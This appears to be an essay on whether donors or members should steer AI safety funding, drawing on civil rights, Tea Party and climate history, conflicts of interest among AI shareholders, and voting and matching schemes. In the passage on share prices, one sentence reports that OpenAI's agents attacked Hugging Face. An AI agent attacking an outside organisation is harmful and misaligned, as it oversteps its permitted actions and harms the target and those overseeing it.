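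James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP, was the only Black member of the fund's board. In 1924 he had advised it to put the fight against lynching first and listed school funding last. A 1929 proposal for a campaign costing about $300,000 included $10,000 for fighting lynching, the smallest item in the budget. By 1930 the plan had shrunk to $100,000 for four kinds of lawsuit, none of them about racial violence.

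The letters between the two sides show how an applicant adapts to a funder. Walter White, who was succeeding Johnson at the NAACP, asked the fund's Morris Ernst to say exactly what he wanted and promised, "I will give you what you want." When White sent a draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship". Francis reads this as reluctant compliance by an organisation that couldn't afford to lose the money. It could also be a fundraiser's ordinary politeness, although White later protested when the fund cut other subjects the NAACP cared about.

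Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, argues that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for choosing education. W.E.B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, had asked the fund to pay for a study of southern schools. Johnson thought better schooling would help Black workers join the labour movement. A victory in court might also redirect state school budgets, which were far larger than any grant. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, therefore treats the lawsuits as part of the effort to organise Black workers.

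The fund's own directors approved the education campaign by only six votes to five. The Communists on the board and Roger Baldwin, its dominant figure, opposed it. Garland later complained that the gifts to the NAACP weren't radical enough. Witt once suggested that the NAACP had co-opted the fund, and now describes the relationship as "mutual remaking".

The evidence that the grant changed what the NAACP did is stronger than the evidence that its leaders didn't want the change. But even the evidence that its work changed is limited. A board managing an education grant would discuss education more even if its priorities hadn't changed, and the NAACP kept lobbying Congress for a law against lynching through the 1930s. Johnson may have wanted the change, since he sat on the three-person committee that drafted the plan, though he had to deal there with colleagues who controlled the money.

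Because of the stock market crash, the fund paid barely $30,000 of what it had promised, about 3% of its total spending. This was still a large sum for the NAACP, whose legal defence fund had held $1,068 in 1924. A small share of a funder's spending can greatly change a poor organisation.

If the members had controlled the money, they would probably have kept racial violence first. Francis found that local branches were sending a growing number of letters about it. But the NAACP already depended mainly on its members for money, and they had not come close to raising the $25,000 to $50,000 it wanted for legal defence. Members might also have accepted the education campaign if someone had offered to pay for it. Black teachers, who were important members of many branches, supported lawsuits for equal pay. Nobody can tell how members would have voted, or whether *Brown* would have come later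 without the grant.

### Foundations and Black protest

The NAACP is only one organisation and may be unusual. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, compares the timing of foundation grants and protests across the Black movement as a whole from the 1950s to 1980.

Most of the foundation money arrived after sit-ins and marches had already spread, which counts against the theory that rich patrons created the movement. Jenkins and Eckert also concluded that the movement declined mainly for reasons other than the grants, which counts against the theory that foundations bought the protesters off. Instead, the foundations channelled the movement towards court cases and lobbying by giving most of their money to professional organisations with lawyers and paid staff.

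The Voter Education Project, the subject of a book by Evan Faulkenbury, shows how channelling can surprise funders. In 1962, with the Kennedy administration's encouragement, several foundations began funding voter registration in the South. Officials hoped it would cause less trouble than sit-ins and Freedom Rides. Some student activists suspected the money was a bribe to stop protesting, but many decided to register voters and keep protesting. In Mississippi, whites attacked people who tried to register voters, so registration led to confrontation anyway. The project also helped to register hundreds of thousands of Black southerners.

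Members largely controlled the civil rights movement for several years, which gives some evidence of what members do when they are in charge. Students, churches and small donors sustained the early sit-ins. They might well have kept protesting without foundation money, but they would have struggled to pay for years of litigation or for voter registration drives across the South.

### The Tea Party and Social Security

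Members can sometimes resist their funders if they have power that doesn't depend on money. For *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012), the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed activists and attended meetings in Massachusetts, Virginia and Arizona. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that arose in 2009, had roughly a thousand local groups. National organisations with rich backers, such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, gave it publicity and training.

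Those national organisations had long wanted to cut or privatise Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (public health insurance for the elderly). Many local members relied on these programmes and felt they had earned them by working. They objected to spending on people they considered undeserving. In an April 2010 poll by the *New York Times* and CBS, 62% of Tea Party supporters said that Social Security and Medicare were worth what they cost taxpayers.

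The two sides could ignore this for a while because both opposed President Obama. In 2011, House Republicans passed a budget that would have replaced traditional Medicare with subsidies for private insurance, but it exempted everyone then 55 or older. In the 2016 primaries, Donald Trump promised not to cut Social Security or Medicare and won the nomination without support from the donor network around Charles and David Koch, who had backed Americans for Prosperity.

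If the members had controlled the money from the start, national Tea Party groups would probably have talked less about privatisation and more about immigration, which greatly worried the people Skocpol and Williamson met. It is harder to say whether there would have been a national movement without the publicity. Trump won the nomination for many reasons besides pensions, so his win doesn't prove that members defeated their funders on that issue.

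The AI safety movement has no equivalent of a primary, because nobody elects its grantmakers.

### The climate bill that failed

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. A year later Senate leaders gave up on a similar bill. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Skocpol blames the failure partly on the strategy of the bill's supporters. Large environmental groups had negotiated with corporations in a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership, expecting that a bargain among insiders would win over Congress. The groups spent too little on organising people in the states who could put pressure on hesitant senators.

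She contrasts this with the health care reform that Congress passed in March 2010. Its supporters had also bargained with industry, but a coalition called Health Care for America Now had organised across the country. She thinks a climate bill that returned permit proceeds to citizens as regular payments would have given ordinary people a reason to fight for it.

Her critics reply that no amount of organising was likely to win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The country was in a deep slump, Republicans had turned against climate legislation, and several Democratic senators came from states that depended on coal. Even in the House, 44 Democrats had voted against the bill. Joe Romm, a climate writer who had supported it, put much more of the blame on Obama for not pushing hard enough. The comparison with health care is also flawed because Democrats had wanted health reform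 for decades and were more united on it.

Later events partly support both sides. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history. It passed the Senate 51 to 50 under a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, which suggests that the 60-vote rule had mattered a lot. But the law mainly offered subsidies rather than raising energy prices, which fits Skocpol's view that a climate policy needs visible benefits.

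Giving members control of the environmental groups might not have changed much in 2009. Many members sent a cheque once a year and had never attended a meeting, so they might have been happy to leave the bargaining to experts. More organising would have helped only if it had changed enough senators' votes, and there was no other vote under the same conditions to show whether it could have.

Pause campaigners make an argument much like Skocpol's. PauseAI, an international network separate from PauseAI US, reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with it at a Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. On this view, another policy briefing would have added little because she lacked voters who would reward her for acting.

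### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Funders who prefer quiet lobbying often fear that protesters will discredit it. A movement's more radical groups can help or harm its moderate ones, which is known as the radical flank effect.

The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) traced the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Moderate groups received much more money as radical ones became prominent, especially after the urban riots of the late 1960s. White donors seem to have turned to moderates because the radicals alarmed them. Groups that adopted more radical positions, such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, lost outside support. Haines had no comparison group of movements without radicals, so his figures can't separate the radicals' effect from the effects of a growing economy or new civil rights laws.

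Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, about the animal rights and climate movements. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but participants were randomly assigned to read about either a radical or a non-radical faction in the same movement. A faction that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderate group by making it seem less radical in comparison. A radical agenda had no such effect. Participants were rating groups they had just read about, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or whether anyone would donate.

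Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate protest group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. If a fifth of respondents had changed their answers in either direction, chance alone could have shifted support by up to about 2.3 points, so the rise is only just outside that range. A United Nations climate conference also began that week, and people who follow the news would have heard about both the conference and the protests.

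Voters may react differently from donors. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near non-violent protests. For 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, to estimate that violent protests shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%. The unrest that brought money to moderate groups in Haines's figures may therefore also have caused their political allies to lose the 1968 presidential election.

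These results apply only partly to PauseAI. Its demand is radical, but its British branch rules out violence and deliberately uses a measured tone. In the experiments, a radical demand without radical tactics did not help moderates. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, is closer to Just Stop Oil. None of the studies measured the reactions of congressional staff or AI experts, whose opinions matter most to the funders.

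If radical groups help moderate ones, a gap between funders and members could be useful. Funders could pay for lobbyists while members organised protests that made the lobbyists look reasonable. This division of labour would work only if the protest groups found enough money to survive.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, ran out of money and closed in 2025. It wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. The center can't show that these changes reduced the danger from AI, and a former employee says its overall impact isn't really known.

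The former employee blames both the centre and its funders. The centre hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funding world said these problems explained most of the centre's trouble raising money, and the former employee came to give the problems more weight.

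But the former employee also thinks that funders set too high a bar for advocacy. By one rough estimate, lobbying and similar advocacy get about 2.5% of AI safety money (plausibly 1% to 15%). AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate. Major funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, so they may find research proposals easier to judge. More than ten programmes train people for research, but none trains them specifically for advocacy.

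Funders have a reasonable case for being strict. A failed research grant usually wastes only money, whereas a clumsy lobbyist could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades. Funders also disagreed about the centre. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once. Open Philanthropy didn't, but it did recommend a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bigger advocacy group that works on a wider range of AI issues and is led by a former congressman. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund advocacy, though the grant doesn't show whether the foundation preferred the group's milder message or its more experienced staff.

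If members had controlled the money, advocacy as a whole might have received more. If about $800 million a year goes to AI safety, advocacy's 2.5% share is $20 million, and members who wanted to spend 10% would have raised it to $80 million. The questionnaire item on dividing $100 would show whether members want that. Even then, the extra money might have gone to better-run groups instead of the centre. But members might also have been more forgiving of the centre than the funders were, since most would have known about its 406 meetings but not about its staffing problems.

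### Grassroots groups short of money

PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since it started in 2023, while building a presence in more than 15 countries. That is about $200,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. In mid-2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. Its British branch, which costs about £100,000 a year, had funding only until the end of June, and a donation appeal had raised about £5,000.

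PauseAI roughly shows how a campaign behaves when large funders don't set its agenda. It has kept asking for a global pause. The British branch admits that watering down its message would often help in the short term, and sees the group's name as a safeguard against doing so. It also helped organise a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026, which it describes as the largest protest until then to focus only on AI's risks. Because of this independence, a few months of weak fundraising could close it.

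Members could pay for such a group themselves, but it would be expensive. If only the 300 marchers covered the British branch's costs, each would owe about £330 a year, or £50 if 2,000 members paid. PauseAI says it has thousands of supporters worldwide, and 4,000 of them could raise $200,000 a year by giving $50 each. They haven't given this much, but that doesn't prove they care little. Each may reasonably hope that others will pay, and many already give their time.

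In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (25 November 2026), Gates calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates argues that the time left to slow AI down is probably short, so money would help most if it arrived within weeks. Gates also warns that groups short of money can develop a scarcity mindset and stop attempting ambitious projects. A funder could therefore weaken a campaign by withholding or delaying money, without objecting to its policy.

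Gates founded one of the groups, Humans in Control, in January 2026 and handed it over in August, so Gates knows the groups well but also has a reason to think highly of grassroots work. Most of the groups wrote their own descriptions for the appeal, and nobody independently checked their claims. The appeal is good evidence that these groups want more money, but not of how much they would achieve with it.

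Humans in Control guards against one kind of capture by refusing donations from the founders and top executives of the leading AI companies. It accepts donations from the companies' other employees, many of whom own AI shares, so the rule limits the influence of founders and executives more than the influence of the industry's wealth.

Some established figures have meanwhile become more supportive of public pressure. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues that the public could influence AI more than the companies do if people treated it as a top priority. Open Philanthropy has long been one of the charity's main funders, so a group that depends on a large foundation can evidently call for mass pressure. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) disputes the fear, common among the author's colleagues, that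 involving the public is dangerous. This suggests that the caution comes partly from the movement's professionals, not only its donors.

Rich supporters have been more willing to fund election campaigns. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that political action committees (PACs) favouring AI safety or populist limits on AI had spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterms by 6 November, while their pro-industry opponents had spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million is 74 times what PauseAI has ever spent. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups opposed lost, though some might have lost anyway.

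Members might have divided that money differently, but no one has surveyed them about it. They might have wanted more local organisers and fewer advertisements, or thought defeating a hostile candidate before November was more urgent than building a group that would take years to grow.

### The charge of manufactured support

Concentrated funding gives a movement's opponents an easy accusation. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, describes the push to slow AI as a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. It links two non-profits that helped organise the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, to effective altruism through their funders and their leaders' past jobs and political donations.

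Some of these links are real, and the letter disclosed the two groups' help, but others are weak. One of Guidelight's leaders worked at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and Wang notes that Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But FTX collapsed in 2022, two years before that job began.

The larger problem is that shared funding is almost inevitable in AI safety. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of the field's philanthropic money came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. Suppose one funder supports 70% of the groups in a field, and someone picks five groups at random. The chance that it supports at least two of them is:

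1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = **97%**

An investigator would therefore almost always find a common funder, whether or not the groups had spoken to each other. Emails planning a joint campaign would be much better evidence of coordination, but even those wouldn't show that the support was fake, since groups that sincerely agree often work together.

The industry's side has concentrated funding too. Leading the Future got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. By October 2026 it was struggling. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

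A better test of whether support is manufactured is whether people act on it without being paid. In the 2026 elections, according to Gage, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states. Rich donors can pay for advertisements, but they can't see how anyone votes. The results are good evidence that many Americans really are unhappy with the AI industry. They are much weaker evidence of support for a pause, because a voter may oppose a data centre over electricity bills or noise and have no view on superintelligence.

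If thousands of small donors had paid for the movement, Wang would have had fewer connections to draw, though the accusation might have come anyway. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, called the Tea Party "astroturf", meaning fake grass roots. She was right that rich people were helping to promote it, but Skocpol and Williamson also found real local groups whose members disagreed with those backers about Social Security.

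## How much say members should have over the money

If thousands of members paid for the AI safety movement, they could steer it by choosing what to pay for. A few donors pay for most of it, so members get a say only if the donors offer one. Whether the donors should offer one depends partly on who has a right to decide and partly on who would decide better.

### The case for donor control

The simplest argument for letting donors decide is that the money belongs to them, and people may spend their own money on any lawful cause. This implies that members can't demand a vote, but not that donors would be wrong to offer one.

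Tax deductions complicate the first premise. An American in the top bracket who deducts a charitable gift gets roughly a third of it back in lower taxes, so the public bears part of the cost. But that would give a claim on the money to taxpayers in general, hardly any of whom are effective altruists.

Another argument for donor control is that donors have to answer for how their money is used. If a grantee does something reckless, journalists will name the donor. But members also have to answer for donors. When FTX collapsed in 2022, effective altruists who had never met Sam Bankman-Fried had to explain his conduct to their friends. If people should control what they have to answer for, members should have some control over the money too.

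Donors can also support work that governments and companies won't. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments have to justify themselves to voters and companies to shareholders, while philanthropists are free to back research that may take decades to produce results. Her examples include the work that led to the contraceptive pill. Alexander Berger similarly told Smith that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but wouldn't win majority support. The public would surely have voted against funding AI safety when the foundation began doing so in 2015.

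That is a good reason not to let the general public vote on grants, but a weaker reason to exclude members, who joined because they cared about a problem that most people ignored. By Berger's test, a pause may even need philanthropy less than other causes do, since in most polls a majority supports it. But few of those supporters treat AI as their most important issue.

Finally, the members are unelected too. A treaty halting AI development would affect eight billion people, and a vote among 10,000 who happened to join a movement has no more authority over them than a billionaire's opinion does. Anyone can join, so one side could sign up 1,000 supporters the week before a vote. These are good reasons not to call a members' vote democratic. But members would only be choosing their own movement's campaigns, as trade unionists do without consulting the rest of the country. The comparison would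 be closer if the movement's members paid dues, as union members do.

### The case for member influence

Many members support the movement by volunteering or by working for less than they could earn elsewhere. If 2,000 staff each give up $50,000 a year this way, they are in effect donating $100 million a year, as much as Manifund expects the Astralis Foundation to give in 2026.

Members' labour probably doesn't earn them a say over the money, since staff agreed to their salaries and can leave. But donors' money and workers' labour achieve little without each other, so it seems right that neither group should expect to set the strategy alone. This argument doesn't support giving a say to people who only read the forum, or to safety researchers whom AI companies pay very well.

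Two political philosophers object instead to the power that large gifts can give donors. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich argues that big philanthropy is an exercise of power, often with a tax subsidy and little accountability. He still defends foundations that use their freedom to try long-term experiments, which governments can later adopt or reject. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), thinks that even a gift that does good can be objectionable if it lets the donor make decisions that citizens should make together.

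Grants to shape federal AI law raise this worry, whether they pay for work on testing standards or on a pause. But donors hold this power over the public as a whole. Reich's and Saunders-Hastings's arguments therefore support stronger legislatures, more disclosure, or perhaps an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, rather than giving the power to effective altruists with less money.

These arguments support consulting members and explaining decisions to them, but none of them gives members a right to control the grants. Whether members should have more say than that depends on whether their judgement would improve the decisions.

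### Would many judges do better than a few?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a result now called the jury theorem. It applies to groups voting on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

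Among 101 people who are each right 55% of the time, an average of 55.55 are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about one standard deviation below the average and happens 16% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. But if each person is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

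Members of a movement don't make independent errors, because they read the same posts and listen to the same people. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, n people carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

With a correlation of 0.1, the 101 people are equivalent to about nine independent people, and their majority is right only about 62% of the time. That is a small correlation, since one member being right raises another's chance of being right only from 55% to 59.5%. But adding people can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, so even 10,000 members would be equivalent to only about ten.

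The same correction applies to foundation staff, who share colleagues, memos and often an office. The figures below assume that each of Coefficient Giving's 43 AI grantmakers is right 60% of the time.

| Group | Correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 members, each right 55% of the time | 0 | 101 | 84% |
| The same members | 0.1 | 9.2 | 62% |
| 43 grantmakers, each right 60% of the time | 0 | 43 | 91% |
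| The same grantmakers | 0.1 | 8.3 | 72% |
| The same grantmakers | 0.3 | 3.2 | 64% |

If the grantmakers' errors correlate at 0.3, most of the advantage of their expertise disappears, and hiring more people like them would barely help. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are maybe 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. At that correlation, 30 of them are equivalent to 3.1 independent judges and 60 to 3.2. In practice, the grantmakers don't decide grants by majority vote.

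Consulting members can help even if they are slightly worse judges than the grantmakers. Suppose the members' majority is right 62% of the time and the grantmakers 64%, the two groups' errors are unrelated, and both answers start out equally likely. When the groups agree, they are right 74% of the time. When they disagree, the grantmakers are right only 52% of the time, so a foundation should be close to undecided if it learns that most members disagree with it. But if members mostly copy the foundation, it learns very little from their agreement.

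The theorem covers only questions with a right answer, such as whether inspectors could find a secret data centre. Whether a safer world is worth a five-year delay to new medicines has no right answer, or at least none that a vote can reveal. Asking members about that shows what they value, but someone still has to argue that their values should count.

### When donors own AI shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes promised gifts worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November, made up of shares pledged by employees, the company's matching gifts and a new company fund. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's filing describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions"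 of intent. Much of the money may go to causes other than AI.

Because these gifts are in shares, each dollar off the share price takes about $1.6 billion from the $144 billion.

Promising shares to charity doesn't remove a donor's conflict of interest. An employee with $10 million in shares might pledge half, which Anthropic would match three to one, as it does for longer-serving staff. Charities would then stand to receive $20 million. A pause law that halved the share price would cost the employee $2.5 million and the charities $10 million, so even someone indifferent to personal wealth would have a reason to oppose it. They might still support the law if they thought it would prevent a catastrophe, but the pledge makes opposition easier to justify.

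The company's fund is more closely tied to the share price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the shares to it and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose by 50% and the board added the 2%, the fund would be worth 2.1 times as much (1.5 × 7/5). The company owns the fund outright but has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, so they can't pay for a campaign for or against a pause. Separately, Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

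The conflict is sharpest when the money goes to groups that check the donors' employer. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy (Fortune, 2025), has pointed out that its employees could become a major source of donations for potential outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* compares how non-profits handle this. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI have published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Transformer also has a stake in the subject, since Coefficient Giving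 is its main funder.

The philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that donors would struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something held the whole industry accountable. But he expects Anthropic's staff to mostly honour their pledges, and would be "very enthusiastic" if they spent the money on improving their own industry, which they understand.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that money for scrutinising AI will rise and fall with AI share prices, so it could run out when scrutiny matters most. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of the two outside groups that investigated was Redwood Research, which depends on philanthropic grants. The argument is right if shares fall because of a disaster, but if they fall because AI progress disappoints, there will be less to scrutinise.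 Donors who sell their shares early avoid the problem in both cases.

Berger answered the suspicion that Anthropic's wealth influences his foundation by saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he told Smith that it lacks the personal stakes of the other players. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and the legal team can bring in an independent reviewer or take investigators off a grant. Staff must also disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they accept from a grantee. The published summary of the policy contains no rule about the donors' own investments.

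That omission makes sense if the money simply belongs to the donors. An employee who handles someone else's money can have a conflict of interest because they owe that person loyalty. Donors spending their own money have one only if they owe something to somebody else, such as the taxpayers who subsidise the gift or the public that relies on the reviewers they fund.

A donor can own AI shares and still support restrictions on AI. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, backs such restrictions and has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. But donors could remove much of the doubt about their motives by selling their AI shares before paying for AI policy work, or by handing them irrevocably to an independent body that must sell them. Most of Anthropic's shareholders can't do this yet. Many employees have to wait until spring 2027, and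 the founders may have to wait until November.

### Several funders

When a movement has several independent funders, a group that one funder rejects can apply to another, though this gives members no vote. If each funder backs a good proposal half the time, a single funder misses half of the good ones, while five independent funders together miss only about 3% (0.5⁵).

The drawback is that a harmful project needs only one funder. If each funder has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous project, the chance that at least one approves it rises from 10% with one funder to 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵). Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Funders can reduce it by telling each other why they refused a grant, but the more they talk, the less independent their judgements become. If funders don't talk, applicants can exploit this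 by hiding earlier refusals or telling each funder that another is about to commit.

Transformer notes that Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". New donors won't do that if they simply give through Coefficient Giving. The largest funder turned down PauseAI US, but two others supported it. This is a small example of how separate funders can support a group that one of them rejects, though it isn't evidence of what members want.

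### Combining evaluators' judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method, in which a panel of evaluators estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant and how quickly that benefit falls as the applicant receives more. Software then lets the evaluators take turns allocating money, each choosing whatever they value most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). An applicant with one enthusiastic supporter can therefore win a grant even if a majority vote would give it nothing.

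In 2025 twelve evaluators recommended grants totalling $34.3 million of Tallinn's money, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. They recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. Nearly all of that came from one panel of three evaluators, and a simulated evaluator that averaged all twelve people's views gave the institute nothing. Most of the $1.6 million was also conditional on outside donors contributing.

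Tallinn keeps a good deal of control because he decides how far to trust each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. The results reflect the views of a dozen selected experts, which may be very different from members' views.

Applicants can game the method by asking for more than they need. In a 2021 version, the software assumed by default that the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line from an applicant's first dollar to the last one it could use. If evaluators stopped giving when an extra dollar did half as much good as the first, a group that said it could use $200,000 would get $100,000, and one that said it could use $1 million would get $500,000. Evaluators can game the method too, by leaving a popular applicant to their colleagues and spending their own share on personal favourites.

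### Letting members vote

The EA Forum's donation elections let members decide how to divide a very small amount of money. In 2023, 341 people voted on how to divide $34,856. In 2025, 314 people voted and the winners shared about $15,200, or 0.003% of what AI safety funders gave that year.

Voters rank the charities, and the organisers repeatedly eliminate the one with the fewest first choices until three remain. This method can remove a charity that nearly everyone likes but few rank first. When someone recounted the 2024 ballots using all the rankings, the same three charities won in a different order.

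The elections are evidence of members' preferences, but they are easy to misread. The 2025 winners were two animal welfare organisations and a malaria charity. Voters were choosing where a little extra money should go, so someone who thought AI safety mattered most might have voted for a shrimp charity because Coefficient Giving already spends so much on AI. The rules in the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* also limited the ballot to charities and charity-sponsored projects that had posted during a particular week.

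Only people whose accounts predated the announcement could vote, which stopped anyone from creating fake voters afterwards. But a campaign could still email supporters who already had accounts, and thirty of them would have been nearly a tenth of the 2025 electorate.

### Quadratic funding

In quadratic funding, members give their own money to projects and a large donor tops up the gifts by a formula that favours projects with many supporters. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set it out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). Take the square root of each gift, add up the roots and square the sum:

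**project's total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²**

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual gifts, and the large donor pays the difference between this total and what people gave. If the donor's pool is too small, every project's match shrinks in proportion. In this example, three projects each raise $400 and share a pool of $10,200:

| Project | Gifts | Total under the formula | Match under the formula | Match from the pool |
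|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause campaign | 100 people give $4 | $40,000 | $39,600 | $9,900 |
| Research group | 4 people give $100 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $300 |
| Policy institute | 1 person gives $400 | $400 | $0 | $0 |

The formula addresses free-riding. Suppose each of the campaign's 100 supporters gets one cent of benefit from every dollar it spends. Together they gain a dollar, so the spending is just worthwhile, but no individual would give a dollar to get back a cent. With full matching, if someone who has given $4 gives another dollar, the campaign's total rises by about $100, and that person gets back about a dollar in benefit. The small pool in the example would greatly weaken this incentive.

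Matching on this scale encourages fraud. If the policy institute's donor opened 100 accounts and gave $4 from each, the institute's match would rise from nothing to about $5,020, and the pause campaign's would fall to the same amount. Real people could get the same effect by colluding. In October 2025 the donation platform Giveth divided a $200,000 pool among 55 software projects. It used a version of the formula that gives less weight to groups of donors with similar giving patterns, but its staff still had to search for fake donors by hand.

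The gifts are in one respect better evidence of members' preferences than votes are, because giving costs money. Larger gifts count for more, but not in proportion to their size. Before the final squaring, someone who gives $100 counts five times as much as someone who gives $4, not 25 times. But the gifts leave out members who can't afford to give, and the organisers have to check that the donors are members.

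### Regranting, and choosing people by lot

In regranting, a funder gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Manifund regrants more than $2 million a year, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 per person and decisions within a week. The FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 people in 2022, but FTX collapsed before anyone could judge most of the results. Regrantors can find small projects that a foundation would miss, but they can also fund their friends or agree to fund each other's friends.

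Regranting normally shows the preferences of people whom a funder or platform already trusts. A funder could instead learn what members prefer by choosing regrantors at random from the movement's combined staff, event and newsletter lists. With $10 million, or 1% of what Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to spend on AI safety in 2026, it could give 200 members $50,000 each to allocate. If the share that each member gave to pause campaigns had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average share would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

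The funder would have to keep the winners' names secret until the money had gone out, so that applicants couldn't lobby them. It would also have to bar winners from funding their own employers. People missing from the lists would still have no chance of selection. But a campaign couldn't win by mobilising its supporters, as it can in a forum election, and members would be making real grants instead of answering a hypothetical question about how to divide $100.
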